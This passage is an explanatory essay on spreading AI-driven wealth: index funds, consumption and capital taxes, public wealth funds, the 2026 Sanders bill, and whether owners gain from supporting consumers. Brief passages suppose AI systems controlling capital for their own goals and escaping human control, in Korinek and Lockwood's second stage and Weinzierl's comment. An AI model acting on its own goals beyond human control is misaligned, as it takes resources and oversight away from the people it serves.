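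If people stay in control, Mowshowitz sees less of a problem than Trammell and Patel do. He thinks a very small tax on a very rich economy could keep everyone comfortable, and he wouldn't mind if other people owned galaxies, though Patel would. Mowshowitz concedes that great wealth can buy political power, which the wealthy could use to abolish the tax.

### Buying a share of AI in advance

In the interview with Patel, Trammell said that even modest savings could buy a lot. If machines become productive enough to replace most workers, they should also earn high returns or make goods much cheaper. At a return of 30% a year, $5,000 in an index fund, which holds shares in many companies, would grow to about $69,000 in ten years, but someone with no savings would not benefit from that return.

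He gave similar advice for countries that make neither AI nor the chips it uses. They could set up public funds to invest in AI's supply chain, or they could help their citizens buy shares. He would put this ahead of retraining workers, because AI could arrive quickly, but he would do some of both in case it doesn't.

Patel worried that an ordinary index fund might miss the companies that make most of the money. He guessed that Nigeria doesn't own much of Anthropic or SK Hynix, a Korean memory chip maker. Trammell was less concerned because private firms account for well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and because he expected the leading AI companies to list their shares.

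AI companies also might not keep the profits. Imas said that almost everyone in New York depends on the power company Con Edison, but most of the benefit of electricity went to the people and firms that use it, whereas social media platforms kept much of the gain from their products. Imas thinks AI could turn out more like electricity if free models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones. Owning an index fund would then be enough to share in the gains, because the companies in it would all benefit from cheap AI.

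Suppose AI saves an accounting firm $70 on a task. If only one company can supply the AI, the firm might have to pay it $60 of that. If ten suppliers compete, the firm might pay $2 and keep $68, until competition with other accountants forces it to pass the saving on to its clients. A pensioner with $20,000 a year would gain as much if all prices halved as if the pension doubled. But lower prices don't help someone with no income. The profits could also move to the owners of whatever remains scarce, such as land and energy.

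Another drawback of competition, which Trammell raised, is that AI companies racing one another may take less care over safety. He suggested that a company with a comfortable lead could still spread its gains widely if many people owned its shares.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht is more pessimistic about countries without advanced AI of their own. AI can take such countries' export customers even if the countries never use it, while the taxes on AI profits go to the American government, which answers to American voters. These countries may also be unable to buy the best AI. When Anthropic gave a few organisations early access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, the initial list included none outside the United States. Shares would give these countries some income from AI, but no say over who gets to use it.

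### Taxing consumption instead of wages

Governments could also support people who own no shares, but they now rely heavily on wage taxes. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) analyzes what governments could tax instead at two stages of AI development. In the first stage, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces.

The most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

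(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but less than 10% when the labour share is 10%. American governments collect about 25% of GDP in taxes. By this formula, no tax on wages could raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29%.

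Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption instead, because it reaches owners as well as workers. With a 25% tax on everything people buy, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods and pays $20 in tax, whether the $100 came from wages or from shares. This has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth.

A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. If $100 buys $80 worth of goods after tax, then saving it at a 10% return gives $110, which buys $88 worth, also 10% more. A tax on investment income would reduce that reward. To replace all current American taxes, the consumption tax would have to be about 37.5%.

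If nobody earned wages, the consumption tax rate could go much higher, because it would no longer discourage anyone from working. Suppose that without the tax, an owner would consume 100 a year and a neighbour nothing. If the government taxes consumption at 100% and divides the revenue equally between them, the owner consumes 75 and the neighbour 25. At 400%, they consume 60 and 40. In practice, people would evade such a tax or make more things at home, so Korinek and Lockwood would add some tax on investment income when the consumption tax can't go high enough.

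They also favour taxing income from things nobody can produce more of, such as land, radio frequencies and orbital slots for satellites. A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. But by Trammell and Patel's figures, natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, so such a tax couldn't replace wages for most people.

The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI itself. Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's AI subscription or robot cleaner, but not, at this stage, the robots in a factory, because that would discourage investment. (The automation tax that Falk and Tsoukalas propose has a different purpose, which is to change how much firms automate.)

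A consumption tax takes only a small share of income from owners who spend little of their income on consumption. The hypothetical owner with an income of $5.5 billion who consumes $100 million a year would pay $37.5 million at a rate of 37.5%, or 0.7% of her income.

### Harvesting the machines

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems, or a few owners who don't want to consume any more themselves, control the capital and use most of what it produces for their own projects. Taxing human consumption then raises very little, so the government has to tax the capital directly.

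The model treats that capital like a growing tree. Each year the AI spends part of its resources on its own goals and the government taxes the rest at a rate τ. People consume the tax revenue, and whatever remains is next year's capital:

people's consumption = τ × γA × K

next year's capital = (1 − τ) × γA × K

K is this year's capital, A is the amount each unit becomes after a year of production, and γ is the share that the AI doesn't spend on its own goals. The table starts with 1,000 units of capital and sets γA at 1.2, so capital would grow 20% a year without the tax.

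| Tax rate | People consume in the first year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48 | 198 | 813 |
| 11% | 132 | 255 | 492 |
| 20% | 240 | 160 | 106 |

A 20% tax at first gives people five times as much as a 4% tax, but the capital shrinks every year, and within ten years people are worse off than they would have been with the lower tax.

The best rate in the basic model is

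τ = 1 − β

where β is how much people value satisfaction next year compared with satisfaction now. If it is 0.96, a common estimate, the best rate is 4%. That sounds low, but the tax applies to the whole stock as well as its growth. In the first year it takes 48 of the 200 units by which the capital would have grown, or 24%.

The best rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI is or what it wants. This result relies on a particular assumption about how people compare small and large incomes. If people care more about keeping their living standards even over time than this assumption implies, they will want more now, when they are poorer than they will be later. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood find a best rate of about 11% for one common set of parameter values.

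All of this assumes that people can still tax the AI. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why an AI beyond human control would allow anyone to tax it. If people remain in control, he thinks taxing capital is less radical than it looks in theory, since most countries already tax dividends and company profits. He argues that such taxes help people see the economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit may outweigh the investment they discourage.

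### Cash or shares

Weinzierl is more worried about people who lose their work, and he doubts that a universal basic income, an equal cash payment to everyone, would be enough for them. He suggests instead paying people extra to work, including at tasks they find meaningful but that pay little today. Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying support to work makes sense only if work has benefits, such as social ties, that people overlook when deciding whether to work.

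A negative income tax tops up low incomes and shrinks as people earn more. If one guarantees $12,000 a year and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of pay, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000 and has $17,000 in total. An equal payment of $12,000 to everyone, along with a 50% tax on pay, would also leave this person with $17,000, so the two policies can have much the same effect.

Both can raise spending quickly, because workers tend to spend more of each extra dollar than owners do. But neither makes employers want more human work.

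A government can also give people a claim on profits. A public wealth fund owns shares on everyone's behalf and pays people part of the shares' value or income. A share endowment, which some economists call universal basic capital, gives each person direct ownership of shares.

| Policy | What it mainly addresses | Who pays | If a government withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cash payments | Lost income and weak spending | Taxpayers, every year | People lose the income at once |
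| Negative income tax | Low pay, lost income and weak spending | Taxpayers, every year | People with jobs keep their pay, and the rest lose everything |
| Public wealth fund | Concentrated ownership | Taxpayers or existing shareholders | Payments stop, and the government keeps the shares |
| Share endowments | Concentrated ownership | Taxpayers or existing shareholders | People keep the shares they have, but nobody receives new ones |

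People can now sell their labour whoever is in power. Imas thinks that if they came to depend on a government cheque for basic needs, they would be dangerously exposed to whoever won the next election. He prefers ownership because a government would have to confiscate property to take away shares that people already own.

But shares take much longer to help. At a 4% payout, $50,000 of shares brings in $2,000 a year, and it takes $500,000 of shares to bring in $20,000 a year. Imas said basic capital would do little for someone who loses a job within six months, so governments would probably need several policies at once. Someone also has to choose which shares people receive. Patel asked what would happen if people received shares in Anthropic and an unknown robotics company then took over the market.

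People might also sell their shares and spend the money, leaving nothing for later or for their children. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend such assets.

How the government gets the shares determines who pays for them. Trammell would rather buy shares with revenue from a broad tax, such as one on consumption, than seize part of a few famous companies. A consumption tax would fall on everyone who shops, including people without shares, though the poorest would probably get back more than they paid.

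### Proposals in 2026

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares and could pay out 5% of their average value each year for direct payments and services such as housing and health care. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

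Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). A payout of 5% would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American. To pay each American $20,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need to be worth about $140 trillion.

Even $1,000 might be hard to pay at first. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because it would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, and Sanders acknowledges that many of them aren't profitable yet.

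The fund would also have votes in the companies, and Sanders wants the public to use them to block harmful uses of AI. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that a government with board seats would have perverse incentives. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, giving the government a reason to help the company grow. The Congressional Research Service has also warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

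President Donald Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, one idea was to put AI shares into "Trump Accounts", which would be a form of share endowment. Another was to put them into a public fund.

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI greatly and permanently reduces demand for labour. He suggested funding it with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax.

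### Do owners need to support their customers?

A single AI company would lose money by giving the public money to spend. If it gave away $100, people might spend $90 of it, and if 2% of that spending went to the company, it would get back $1.80 in sales. So for a single company, this undercuts the argument people sometimes make that AI owners will have to support the public for their own good, since otherwise nobody could buy what AI makes.

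Owners as a group would get back much more. In Imas's example of a slump, wages are 5% of income and many machines stand idle. Suppose the government takes $1 from owners and gives it to workers. Spending rises by 70 cents at first, and by about 92 cents once that money has been spent again through the economy. Owners receive 87 cents of it as income, so they lose 13 cents. In this version of the model, owners can never gain from the transfer, and they break even only if workers spend all of it.

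The result changes if firms invest more when sales rise. In Imas's version with investment, firms invest 15% of what they produce, and owners get back about $1.08 for each dollar they give consumers. So owners can gain by supporting consumers, but only in a slump with idle machines and firms that are ready to expand. Even then, each owner does best if the others pay, so the policy would need a tax to work. Owners might also prefer the central bank to cut interest rates, which wouldn't require them to give anything away.

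The argument fails if the economy is already selling everything it can produce. Suppose owners use all 100 units of output for consumption and new machines. If they give 20 units to other people, they have 80 left, and no extra sales make up for the loss.

Some owners would still gain from transfers that others paid for. A supermarket chain with poor customers would sell more cereal if the government taxed chipmakers and sent the money to its shoppers. Self-interest gives the chain a reason to lobby for that tax and the chipmakers a reason to oppose it.

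AI companies may also support redistribution to protect themselves from voters. The page description of *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

That kind of self-interest lasts only as long as the public has some power over the owners. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of most jobs, since people can have power without being needed for production. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit disagrees and expects people to lose their share of capital, their ability to threaten force and their control of the state together. If he is right, voters would have to secure their shares or payments while they still had influence, and might still lose them later.

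People in other countries have less influence to begin with. A Nigerian accountant who loses her clients to an American AI company can't vote for an American tax, and the company doesn't need her as a customer. Any support from its owners would be charity, unless she or her government already owns shares or Nigeria can tax what the company sells there.
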